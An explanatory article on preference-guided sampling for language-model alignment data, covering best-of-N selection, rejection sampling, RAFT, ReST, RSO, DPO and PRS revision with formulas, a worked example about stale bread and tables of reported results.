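# Preference-guided sampling for alignment data: how selecting better responses shapes what models learn

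## What is preference-guided sampling?

Preference-guided sampling is a way to make training data for language models. A model writes several responses to one prompt, a preference signal ranks them, and developers use the ranking to choose what to train on, usually the best response and often a worse one for contrast. The method is part of post-training, which turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Part of its appeal is that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), and that a model trained on enough of these comparisons can rank further responses without people.

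Suppose a model writes four answers to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" and a scoring model gives each answer a number, where higher is better.

| Candidate | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | The starch slowly recrystallises and the crumb turns firm. A fridge speeds this up; a freezer nearly stops it. | 1.9 |
| B | The starch in the crumb hardens as the loaf ages. | 1.1 |
| C | It gets old and hard. | 0.4 |
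| D | Mould drinks the water in the bread. | −0.6 |

If a developer keeps only the highest-scoring response, A, and trains the model to make it more likely, the result is a dataset of best responses. Marking A as chosen and the lowest-scoring response, D, as rejected gives a best-vs-worst pair, which trains the model to favour A over D. The older method, which is still standard, doesn't use the scores. The developer takes any two responses, say B and C, and asks a person which is better. If the person picks B, the developer marks B as chosen and C as rejected, which gives an ordinary pair.

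The same prompt and batch of responses can teach a model different things, depending on which responses are selected. A alone gives the model an example to copy but doesn't show what was wrong with the others. Pairing A with D shows differences in accuracy, detail and length at once, while pairing B with C mainly shows a difference in how much they explain.

### Generating, ranking, keeping

Every version of the technique combines a way to generate candidate responses, a signal that ranks them and a rule for which to keep. Developers can change any one of these without changing the others, so it helps to consider each separately when reading a result.

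Most developers generate candidate responses by running the same model repeatedly on the same prompt. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probabilities, so repeated runs give different texts. Raising a setting called temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 and 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt as common practice. Developers can also have the model produce new candidates by revising earlier ones. In *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models*, Ye and Ng (2024) add a stated preference to the prompt, such as a wish for concise answers, score a first batch of responses, and have the model criticise and revise the best one. They then add the highest-scoring draft or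 revision to the training set.

The ranking may come from a person, from a reward model (a model trained on human comparisons to score responses) or from a language model acting as judge. Mistakes in the ranking affect which responses are selected and therefore what the model learns. Lambert suggests testing whether selection helps by training one model on the top-scored responses and another on randomly picked responses to the same prompts. If the first model is no better, the scores or the candidate responses weren't useful for those prompts.

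The rule for choosing which responses to keep also affects which prompts stay in the data. Lambert works through a table of five prompts with four scored responses each. Taking the best response to each prompt yields five examples, one per prompt. Taking the five highest-scoring responses in the whole table also yields five examples, but two answer the third prompt and none answers the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. The second rule therefore drops the prompts on which the model did worst. When the training data consists of pairs, the developer must also choose a rejected response, which can be the worst in the batch or a random one of the others.

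### Policies, reward models and the DPO loss

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, the policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. The base distribution is the distribution that candidate responses are sampled from, before any selection. It is often the policy as it was when sampling began.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the responses in a dataset by minimising −log π(y | x) over that dataset. The procedure is the same whether a person wrote the responses or a model wrote them and a reward model selected them, so training on candidate A alone is SFT.

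A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model whose output layer developers replace with one that produces a single number, r(x, y). Its training data are comparisons, and in the standard pipeline these are ordinary pairs: the fine-tuned model produces two answers to a prompt and a labeller states which is better. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta drew the two answers from different variants of its model, at varying temperatures, to get more variety, and collected over a million such judgements. To get from judgements to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

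P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the bread example, A leads D by 2.5, and σ(2.5) is about 0.92, so the reward model predicts that people would prefer A to D about 92% of the time. B leads C by only 0.7, which gives about 67%. Training the reward model adjusts r to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 10 to all four bread scores would change no prediction, and a score of 1.9 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

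The classical use of a reward model is reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates responses and shifts towards those that score well. Developers restrain the shift with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy π, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π_ref is a fixed reference, normally the model as it was after SFT. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. A policy that stopped giving half of its old responses (by probability) and doubled the probability of the rest would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats, away. The nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The policy then maximises

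average reward − β × KL divergence from π_ref

with β setting the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation is short. The policy that best solves the trade-off above has a known form:

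π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

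loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

The quantity β log(π / π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward. It is higher the more training has raised a response's probability relative to the reference. When training starts, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the implied preference between any two responses is 50%. With β at 0.1, a common value, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one raises the implied preference to only about 53%. Reaching the 92% of the A and D pair would require a gap of 25 nats between the two log-ratios. Small shifts in token probabilities can add up to a gap that large over several hundred tokens, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

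The DPO loss does not include the scores. A pair with a margin of 2.5 and a pair with a margin of 0.7 each count as one pair, so guided selection affects DPO only through the responses it puts into the pairs. A low loss also does not mean that the policy would write the chosen response, because the loss measures change relative to the reference. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that after DPO training, the chosen response had a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

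DPO can train on any preference pairs, but it matters who wrote the responses. Data are on-policy when the responses come from the model being trained or a recent version of it. Off-policy pairs can end up contrasting texts the model would hardly ever produce. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes such a case with a small language model. To teach it to refuse unsafe requests, the developers first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses. The model assigned these low probability, and training it towards them inflated the refusal rate and damaged other abilities. The developers then used a system instruction to have the model write its own refusals, and training on those avoided both side effects.

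### Selecting for training and selecting for an answer

Developers can also run the generate-and-score procedure while a user waits. The system draws N responses and shows the user the one with the highest score. This is the original use of best-of-N sampling, and both Lambert and *RewardBench 2* (2025) stress that it doesn't change the model's weights. In the bread example, the user would read A, but the model would be just as likely as before to write D for the next person unless developers also trained it on A.

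Selecting responses for training also takes less computation per query than selecting them at answer time, because the selection happens once and the trained model then generates one response instead of several.

Selecting the best of a model's answers improves the output without changing the model, so the gain doesn't show how much the model would improve if trained on those answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a system that searched the web and wrote answers with references. When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers, human judges preferred it to a single answer from the same system 68% of the time. When the system was instead trained by reinforcement learning against that reward model, which changes the weights, judges preferred its answers to the same baseline only 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the extra attempts may themselves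 help, because the system can visit many more websites and judge what it found with hindsight. If so, part of the 68% comes from searching more, and training a model on the winning answers would not reproduce the full gain.

### From best-of-N to best-vs-worst pairs

The technique grew out of selecting among a model's responses at answer time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) drew between 8 and 512 summaries of a Reddit post from a fine-tuned model and kept the one their reward model scored highest. They presented this as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning that required no training. Some of the selected summaries went to human labellers, whose comparisons helped train later reward models, but the selected text was not yet used to train the policy. A year later, WebGPT applied the same idea to question answering under the name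 rejection sampling, which is still used.

To train Llama 2 in 2023, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. Meta used only this method for most rounds of preference training and added a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm on top of it at the end. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidate answers, and the smaller models trained on the ones selected. Meta used the same approach for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta usually sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt from the latest chat model.

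DPO, also from 2023, trains on pairs of responses, which can be drawn from a batch of scored candidates without further sampling. Later work copied the recipe in SimPO. Meng and colleagues took prompts from a public dataset and sampled five responses to each, at temperature 0.8, from the model they were about to train. They regenerated the responses to bring the data closer to on-policy. They then scored the responses with a small ranking model called PairRM, using the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When they replaced PairRM with a stronger reward model, the trained models improved significantly, although the policy and the selection rule had not changed.

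In *DCRM* (June 2025), Huang and Goyal called pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one the conventional method. Developers still build DPO pairs from scored samples in 2026, but not for every purpose. For example, the Index SLM developers score sampled responses with their own reward model to build pairs for writing tasks, but still construct and annotate by hand the pairs that teach a model to obey constraints such as a length limit.

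## What does a model learn from only the best of N responses?

The simplest dataset selection can produce has one response per prompt, the highest-scoring of N. A model trained on it with SFT learns to imitate the selection procedure. With enough data and capacity, a single draw from the model would have the same distribution as the best of N draws. That distribution determines how good the model could become and how far it would have to move from its starting point.

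### The distribution of the winners

Raw scores are awkward to compare because every reward model has its own scale, so it is easier to work with quantiles. Let F be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than a given response. A response with F = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of what the model would write for that prompt. If ties are rare, F is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single random draw, whatever shape the scores have. The best of N independent draws falls below some level only if all N of them do, so

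P(winner's quantile is at most F) = F^N

The best of four responses falls in the bottom half of the distribution one time in 16, compared with half the time for a single response.

Differentiating F^N gives the probability of each response under best-of-N sampling, with π_ref standing for the base distribution:

π_N(y | x) ≈ N × F^(N−1) × π_ref(y | x)

The formula is approximate because a language model assigns nonzero probability to individual responses. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact version, F^N − (F⁻)^N, where F⁻ is the share of the base distribution that scores strictly lower than the response.

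The multiplier N × F^(N−1) is largest for the best possible response, where it equals N, so no response can become more than N times as likely as it was. An excellent answer that the model writes once in a million attempts will appear at most 64 times in a million after selection from 64. The multiplier is much smaller for worse responses. With N = 16, a median response becomes about 2,000 times rarer. Best-of-N sampling is therefore much better at removing mediocre responses than at finding rare good ones.

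The best of N responses beats a fresh draw with probability N/(N + 1). The best of all N + 1 responses is equally likely to be any of them, so it is one of the original N in N of the N + 1 cases.

The KL divergence from the base distribution is the average of log(N × F^(N−1)) over winners, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log F. For a variable with distribution F^N, log F averages −1/N. Hence

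KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N

The table gives both quantities for three values of N, along with the winner's average score when scores follow a normal distribution.

| N | Chance of beating a fresh draw | Winner's average score, in standard deviations above the mean | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 2.34 | 3.17 |

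The returns diminish quickly. Going from 4 to 16 candidates adds 0.74 standard deviations for 12 more draws, while going from 16 to 64 adds 0.57 for 48 more. For large N, the winner's score grows roughly as the square root of 2 log N, while the divergence grows almost as fast as log N, so each further nat of divergence also adds less to the score. Returns also diminish when rewards have a fixed maximum, which the normal distribution lacks. For such rewards, *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on the gain that also grows only with the square root of log N.

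Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be far smaller when a model often gives the same response. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even with a very large N, selection can only make the good output certain, so the divergence from the original model never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The win rate against a fresh draw from the original model can't exceed 75%, because half of those draws are also good, and each tie counts as half a win. The formula also overestimates the divergence on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where it was already loose at around 20 draws. It is accurate on open-ended prompts, where two draws are almost never identical.

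All of these figures assume that the scorer is right about which response is better. By construction, a reward model will rank the best of 64 responses above a new one about 98.5% of the time. The human judges in the WebGPT experiment agreed with such choices much less often.

### How temperature changes the result

If scores are normally distributed, the average score of the best response is the mean plus the standard deviation times a factor that grows with N. Developers can raise this average by increasing N or by making the candidates more varied. A higher temperature widens the spread of scores, but it usually lowers the mean, since unlikely tokens are more often mistakes.

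Suppose a higher temperature lowers the average score by 0.3 standard deviations and widens the spread by 30%. With four candidates, the two effects almost exactly cancel. With 64, the winner's average rises from 2.34 to about 2.7. High temperature suits large batches, where the extra bad responses only waste the computation used to generate them.

Dong and colleagues measured the effect of sampling temperature with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on dialogue prompts. Before training, the best of eight candidates had an average reward of 3.41 at a temperature of 0.7 but only 2.48 at 1.0, so the drop in average quality outweighed the extra variety. Sampling 32 candidates at 1.0 raised the reward to 3.43. The differences were much smaller after training. With eight candidates, the final models scored 2.20 at 0.7 and 2.14 at 1.0, and the model trained at the higher temperature wrote more varied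 text. They recommend the highest temperature that still gives sensible responses, with a larger batch of candidates to make up for the lower average quality.

### Softer ways to select

Developers can also set a threshold and keep every response above it, rather than only the top one. If a fraction w of the base distribution clears the threshold, the kept responses follow the base distribution with everything below the threshold removed and the rest scaled up by 1/w. Beirami and colleagues show that this distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/w) nats from the base, and that a response drawn from it beats a fresh draw from the base with probability 1 − w/2.

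A threshold that admits the top quarter of responses therefore wins 87.5% of the time, the same as the best of seven. Sampling until a response passes takes four draws on average, so it needs less computation, but the result is 1.39 nats from the base distribution, compared with 1.09 for the best of seven. The threshold diverges more for the same win rate because it boosts a response that barely passes as much as the best one. A developer with limited computation would prefer the threshold, while one who wants to preserve the model's other abilities would prefer best-of-N.

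Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, aimed at a different distribution. Their method, RSO, tries to draw responses from the policy behind the DPO loss, the one that best trades average reward against KL divergence. Nobody can sample from it directly because its formula contains Z(x). Rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique, avoids the problem. It draws a response from π_ref and accepts it with a probability proportional to the ratio between the target and π_ref, scaled so that the highest ratio gives a probability of 1. That ratio is exp(r/β)/Z(x), and its highest value is exp(r_max/β)/Z(x). Dividing one by the other removes Z(x) and leaves

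P(accept) = exp((r − r_max) / β)

In practice, Liu and colleagues draw 64 candidates per prompt, compute r_max from them, and accept eight. After each round, they remove the accepted responses and recompute r_max from the rest.

The four answers about stale bread scored 1.9 (A), 1.1 (B), 0.4 (C) and −0.6 (D). On the first pass at β = 0.5, the method always accepts A, and it accepts B about 20% of the time, C about 5% and D less than 1%. At β = 5, it accepts even D about 61% of the time. As β approaches zero, only the top response survives, which is the hard selection Meta used for Llama 2. As β grows, the method ends up accepting everything. Liu and colleagues advise a small β when the reward model is accurate and a larger one otherwise. They tried 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on summarisation, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate according to the same reward model used for selection.

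When scores are normally distributed, best-of-N sampling diverges more from the base distribution than the RSO target does at the same average score. The RSO target has the same spread as the base distribution and a higher mean, and its divergence in nats is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. It matches the average scores of the best of 4, 16 and 64 at divergences of about 0.53, 1.56 and 2.75 nats, and the divergence of best-of-N sampling is 15 to 20% higher. Best-of-N sampling also narrows the distribution. The scores of best-of-4 winners have a standard deviation of about 0.70, compared with 1 for single draws.

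*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives, under strong assumptions, an approximation in which best-of-N sampling has the same exponential form as the RSO target, with a β that shrinks as N grows. Which target is better depends on the goal. The exponential form gives the highest average reward for a given divergence, while best-of-N is optimal for beating the base model as often as possible. The latter is a result by Gui and colleagues that Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*.

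### Fine-tuning on the winners

SFT on best-of-N winners minimises the average of −log π(y | x) over responses from the best-of-N distribution, π_N. This average equals the KL divergence from π_N to the policy π, plus a constant, so the loss is lowest when π equals π_N.

RAFT, short for reward ranked fine-tuning, does this in rounds. The current model generates K responses to each prompt in a batch, a reward model picks the best one for each, and the current model is fine-tuned on those responses before the next batch. Because the three steps run separately, only one model has to be in memory at a time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, typically needs four in memory at once.

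Dong and colleagues began with a fine-tuned LLaMA model whose responses averaged a reward of 0.77. RAFT with 32 candidates raised this to 2.29, and PPO raised it to 2.08. The human-preferred responses in the original dataset averaged 1.87. On 100 prompts, human judges chose the RAFT model 66 times and the PPO model 14 times. Against a second PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, they chose RAFT 44 times and PPO 32 times. The comparison was not quite even, because memory limits forced Dong and colleagues to train only a small set of added weights with PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model.

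In the same experiments, practice fell short of the theory. The best responses from the initial model at K = 32 averaged a reward of 3.43, while single responses from the model after all rounds of training averaged only 2.29. With K = 8 at the same temperature, the figures were 2.48 and 2.14. The trained models therefore scored below best-of-K selection from the initial model, and the gap was larger at the higher K. Poor generalisation to new prompts may be part of the cause. Dong and colleagues report that at the lowest temperature, rewards were much lower on test prompts than on training prompts.

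More candidates still helped, with the final reward rising from 2.18 to 2.33 when K went from 8 to 32 at a temperature of 0.85. In timing runs at a temperature of 1.0, the same increase in K lengthened training only from 5 hours to about 7, because the larger batches needed fewer rounds.

*Reinforced Self-Training*, or ReST, replaces the single winner with a threshold. In Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, a "Grow" step samples many translations of each sentence and adds them to the original data. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune on whatever scores above a threshold, which rises from one step to the next, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. The loss is

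1[r(x, y) > τ] × (−log π(y | x))

where the first factor is 1 for a response above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Reusing one batch for several steps spreads the cost of generating it. Its drawback is that every rise in τ leaves less data, and Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate at each step to limit overfitting.

On German-to-English translation, the supervised baseline had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step and four Improve steps raised it to 77.8. PPO, with a similar amount of data, reached 71.6, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell by nearly 8 points. Plain SFT on the filtered data beat the more elaborate offline reinforcement learning losses that Gulcehre and colleagues tried. Human raters preferred every ReST variant to the baseline, but their ranking of the variants differed from the reward model's.

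*Beyond Human Data* (2023) justifies filtering statistically by treating it as expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between weighting samples and fitting a model to them. The weights reflect how likely each sample is to earn a high reward. For right-or-wrong tasks, correct solutions get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. In the idealised version, a round of weighting and fitting never reduces a bound on the model's log-probability of success.

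Llama 2's rejection sampling was RAFT at a larger scale, except that the smaller models were trained on the best responses from the 70-billion-parameter model. A small experiment by Dong and colleagues supports that choice. A 2.7-billion-parameter model's average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21 when they trained it on its own best responses, and to 0.74 when they trained it on those of the larger LLaMA model. A stronger model can produce good responses that the smaller model almost never would, so selecting from the smaller model's own samples is unlikely to find them.

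### Matching best-of-N in a single draw

SFT trains on the winning responses but ignores the known formula for their distribution. In 2024, three methods used that formula, aiming for a model that matches the best-of-N distribution while generating only one response per query.

Variational best-of-N, by Amini and colleagues, reverses the KL divergence. Instead of asking the policy to cover everything in π_N, it penalises the policy for writing responses that π_N would rarely contain. Substituting the formula for π_N turns this into a reinforcement learning objective: maximise

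(N − 1) × average of log F − KL divergence from π_ref

The reward is now the logarithm of the quantile, so the reward model's scale no longer matters, and N replaces β.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines both directions. The balance matters because the two divergences are very different in size for best-of-N. When training starts at the base model with N = 64, the divergence that SFT reduces is at most 3.17 nats. For the reverse direction, the formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), N − 1 − log N, gives about 59 nats, because half of what the base model writes is text that best-of-64 sampling would practically never return. A policy trained only in the SFT direction tends to keep some probability on all the winning responses, while one trained only in the reverse direction can settle on a few safe responses.

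BOND also needs fewer samples because it measures improvement against an anchor, a copy of the policy that is updated during training. Small selections accumulate: the best of four draws from a best-of-4 distribution follows (F^4)^4 = F^16, the same distribution as the best of 16 original draws. Sessa and colleagues report that BOND outperformed other reinforcement learning methods on several benchmarks with Google's Gemma models.

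BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, uses the worst of the N responses as well as the best. Under the best-of-N distribution, log(π / π_ref) should be higher for the best response than for the worst by an average of (N − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), which is 5.5 nats for N = 4. BoNBoN combines ordinary SFT on the best response with a squared penalty for deviating from that gap. The DPO loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap widens.

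### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

By 2025 much of this work had moved to mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and the reward is either right or wrong. Selecting correct responses is then a threshold rule, and its target is the base distribution restricted to correct answers. That target is only 0.1 nats from the base distribution for a problem the model solves 90% of the time, compared with 3 nats for one it solves 5% of the time. But a batch of four responses to the harder problem contains a correct answer only 19% of the time, so most of the hardest problems contribute no training examples.

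*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao et al., 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning still has an advantage in this setting. It compared four ways to train on four sampled responses per problem. Reinforce, the basic policy gradient method, raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, scores each response relative to the others in its group. RAFT trains only on correct responses. RAFT++ does the same but also corrects for the policy's drift while reusing a batch, and limits how much credit any one token receives. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

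| Method | Incorrect responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Discarded | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Discarded | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Used in pairs | 48.8 | – |
| PPO | Used | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | Used | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Used | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models, partly because learning from correct responses alone can push a policy in the same average direction as learning from both correct and incorrect ones. Suppose the policy draws fresh responses for every update, and each earns a reward of +1 or −1. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the average update, because a policy can't make all of its responses more likely at once. The rewards become 2 and 0, so incorrect responses no longer contribute to the update. Any difference has to come from small batches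 and from reusing a batch for several updates, both of which happen in real training.

*ReST-RL* (2025) combines selection with reinforcement learning. On coding problems, it filters sampled solutions by reward and keeps only the openings of the selected ones. The model then writes new endings from those openings and learns from their rewards, so it uses the selected solutions as starting points rather than as text to imitate. This did better than both GRPO alone and a version of ReST that trained with DPO.

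### What the discarded responses could have taught

Best-of-64 sampling generates and scores 64 responses, then discards all but the best. SFT on that response raises its probability, which lowers the total probability of all other responses. But the loss doesn't depend on which responses were discarded, so SFT can't specifically lower their probabilities.

The RSO experiments give an idea of how large the disadvantage is. Liu and colleagues trained the same 770-million-parameter model in several ways and had a larger language model compare each version's responses with reference texts. The table gives the share of comparisons each version won.

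| Training data | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Best response only (RAFT, one round) | 54% | 25% |
| Responses above a threshold (ReST, one round) | 34% | 16% |
| Existing human-labelled pairs | 68% | 24% |
| Ordinary pairs from the model's own samples | 69% | 40% |
| Pairs from RSO samples | 72% | 41% |

Training on ordinary pairs, which involves no selection of better responses, beat training on the winners-only data by 15 points on both tasks. RSO sampling added only one to three more points. Human raters favoured RSO more strongly. Choosing among three versions, they picked the RSO model for 48% of summaries, compared with 21% for human-labelled pairs and 10% for ordinary pairs from the model's samples. The table is somewhat unfair to RAFT and ReST, which normally run for more than one round. Training on pairs also doesn't guarantee that a model learns from the rejected responses,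 since some DPO setups behave much like SFT on the chosen ones.

Discarding failures also makes the model's outputs less varied. In the mathematics experiments, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attributed the slowdown to a much faster fall in entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. Once a model writes nearly the same solution every time, the best of four is barely better than the average. They partly avoided this problem without using failures by loosening the limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability, which kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++ in the later stages.

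Removing problems on which all four responses were wrong gave Reinforce its largest improvement. Training on such a problem makes those four responses less likely without indicating what should replace them. Xiong and colleagues argue that most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes from dropping these problems automatically. It does so because when all the rewards in a group are equal, each one's difference from the average is zero. However, subtracting the group average from the rewards in Reinforce also cancels those problems, and it brought no improvement, which fits their explanation poorly.

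Learning mainly from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses can fail too. *Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied RSO's acceptance rule to whole pairs, favouring those with the largest margins. The goal was to teach an 8-billion-parameter model to skip unnecessary reasoning when calling online shopping tools. With the DPO loss alone, the model still reasoned before every call and got 64% of calls right. Adding an SFT term cut reasoning to 6% of calls and raised accuracy to 89%.

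## Can revision and search find better responses than repeated sampling?

In best-of-N sampling, every response starts from the same prompt and none builds on the others. If the fifth of 64 responses is excellent apart from one wrong date, the model still writes the remaining 59 from the prompt alone. Showing the model its earlier responses changes the distribution it samples from. This can make a good response more than N times as likely, which selecting from N independent draws can't do.

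In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical explanation of why repeated sampling wastes draws. They treat a language model as a mixture of styles learned from different sources, some better suited to a given prompt than others. Independent draws sample the styles in their default proportions, but a good response in the context makes the model more likely to continue in the style that produced it. Suppose a careful style accounts for 5% of a model's responses and solves a hard problem 40% of the time, while the other styles never solve it. Each independent draw then succeeds 2% of the time. Once the context contains a response that only the careful style would produce, the next draw succeeds 40% of the time. The rate can't rise further, because in this theory no context makes the model better than its best style. The advantage disappears on easy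 prompts, where collecting good examples takes as many draws as solving the problem.

### How PRS works

Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling (PRS), which Ye and Ng published in 2024, divides a budget of N responses between first drafts and revisions:

1. Add a stated preference to the prompt, such as "I prefer the response to be concise."
2. Sample N₀ drafts and score them with a reward model.
3. Have the model write a critique of the highest-scoring draft, with suggestions for bringing it closer to the preference.
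4. Sample N₁ = N − N₀ revisions, with the prompt, preference, draft and critique all in the context.
5. Score the revisions, pool them with the drafts and keep the highest-scoring response.

Suppose N is 16, split into eight drafts and eight revisions. The prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" and the preference is for practical advice. The best draft explains that starch recrystallises and that freezing nearly stops this, and it scores 1.9. The critique is that the draft offers no help with a loaf that is already stale. Five of the eight revisions score below 1.9, some because they pad the answer with storage tips. The best revision scores 2.4 because it adds that reheating softens the crumb for a while, so PRS keeps it. If no revision had scored above 1.9, PRS would have kept the draft.

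Reserving half of a 16-response budget for revisions leaves PRS with eight drafts. If scores are normally distributed, the best of eight drafts scores about a third of a standard deviation lower on average than the best of 16. Choosing from the drafts and revisions together would make up this loss if the revisions were only as good as fresh drafts. PRS therefore does better than repeated sampling whenever its revisions are better than fresh drafts, even if most revisions score below the best draft.

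In Ye and Ng's tests, splitting the budget evenly between drafts and revisions earned higher rewards than spending it all on drafts or on revisions of a single draft. The even split also usually beat a greedy method that revised the best response so far, one attempt at a time. More layers of revision helped with large budgets but not with a budget of 16 responses.

PRS can also train the model to revise. If a revision beats the best draft, the draft, critique and best revision become a second SFT example, in addition to the one with the winning response. When Ye and Ng left out these revision examples, rewards were lower and performance declined from the third round of training.

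### Separating the preference from the revision

Ye and Ng measured the effect of revision alone by leaving out both the stated preference and the critique. They scored models by length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, which is the share of automated comparisons a model wins, adjusted for response length. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single response scored 22.90, the best of 32 random samples scored 32.94, and the best of 32 from PRS scored 36.70. With only 16 responses, PRS scored 35.05, more than random sampling reached with 32. PRS's lead over random sampling at 32 responses was smaller for Mistral-7B (2.3 points) and Gemma-2-9B (2.2 points).

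The training experiment did use a stated preference. Ye and Ng trained Llama-2-13B for three rounds, with 10,000 prompts per round and 16 responses per prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to those of three opponents on the original AlpacaEval, which doesn't adjust for length.

| Sampling for training | Preference in test prompt | Against text-davinci-003 | Against ChatGPT | Against GPT-4 |
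|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 80.40 | 49.75 | 23.37 |
| Random | Yes | 82.60 | 59.05 | 30.81 |
| Random, with preference in the prompt | Yes | 85.07 | 64.32 | 39.20 |
| PRS | Yes | 86.89 | 72.36 | 43.22 |

Against text-davinci-003, PRS training scored 6.49 points more than random sampling. Adding the preference at test time accounts for 2.20 of those points, and also adding it during sampling accounts for another 2.47. Revision accounts for the remaining 1.82, though that figure includes any benefit from the extra revision examples. The preference accounts for about 72% of the gain against text-davinci-003, 64% against ChatGPT and 80% against GPT-4. These shares are rough because the text-davinci-003 comparison uses 805 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the other two use only 200.

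The preference in this experiment was for "informative, precise, creative, detailed, relevant, and in-depth" responses. Ye and Ng acknowledge that their reward model already favoured such responses and that detail raises scores on AlpacaEval. The model was therefore given a description of what both the reward model and the benchmark rewarded, which may not be what every user wants.

Responses also grew longer. In a separate test that asked for thorough answers, models averaged 379 tokens after training on random samples, 461 after training on samples drawn with a preference, and 508 after training on PRS samples. When the prompt asked for brevity, the PRS model averaged 199 tokens, compared with 176 for the model trained on random samples. Some of the 86.89 may therefore reflect length bias.

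The length-controlled results are better evidence that revision itself helps. Ye and Ng also tested PRS on news summaries, where the preference asked for at most three sentences covering three keywords. Average overlap with reference summaries was 28.35 after training with the preference stated alone and 29.02 after training with PRS. The improvement was consistent over five runs, and length is unlikely to explain it because of the sentence limit. However, the reward used to select training summaries was the same overlap measure.

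### When critiques and revisions fail

Written critiques raised the rewards of revisions for some of the nine models that Ye and Ng used to generate data, but not for others. With Tulu-2-13B-DPO, the best revision beat the best draft less than half the time. If revisions were equivalent to new drafts, and there were equal numbers of each, the best revision would win half the time by chance. Revising therefore probably helped this model no more than sampling again.

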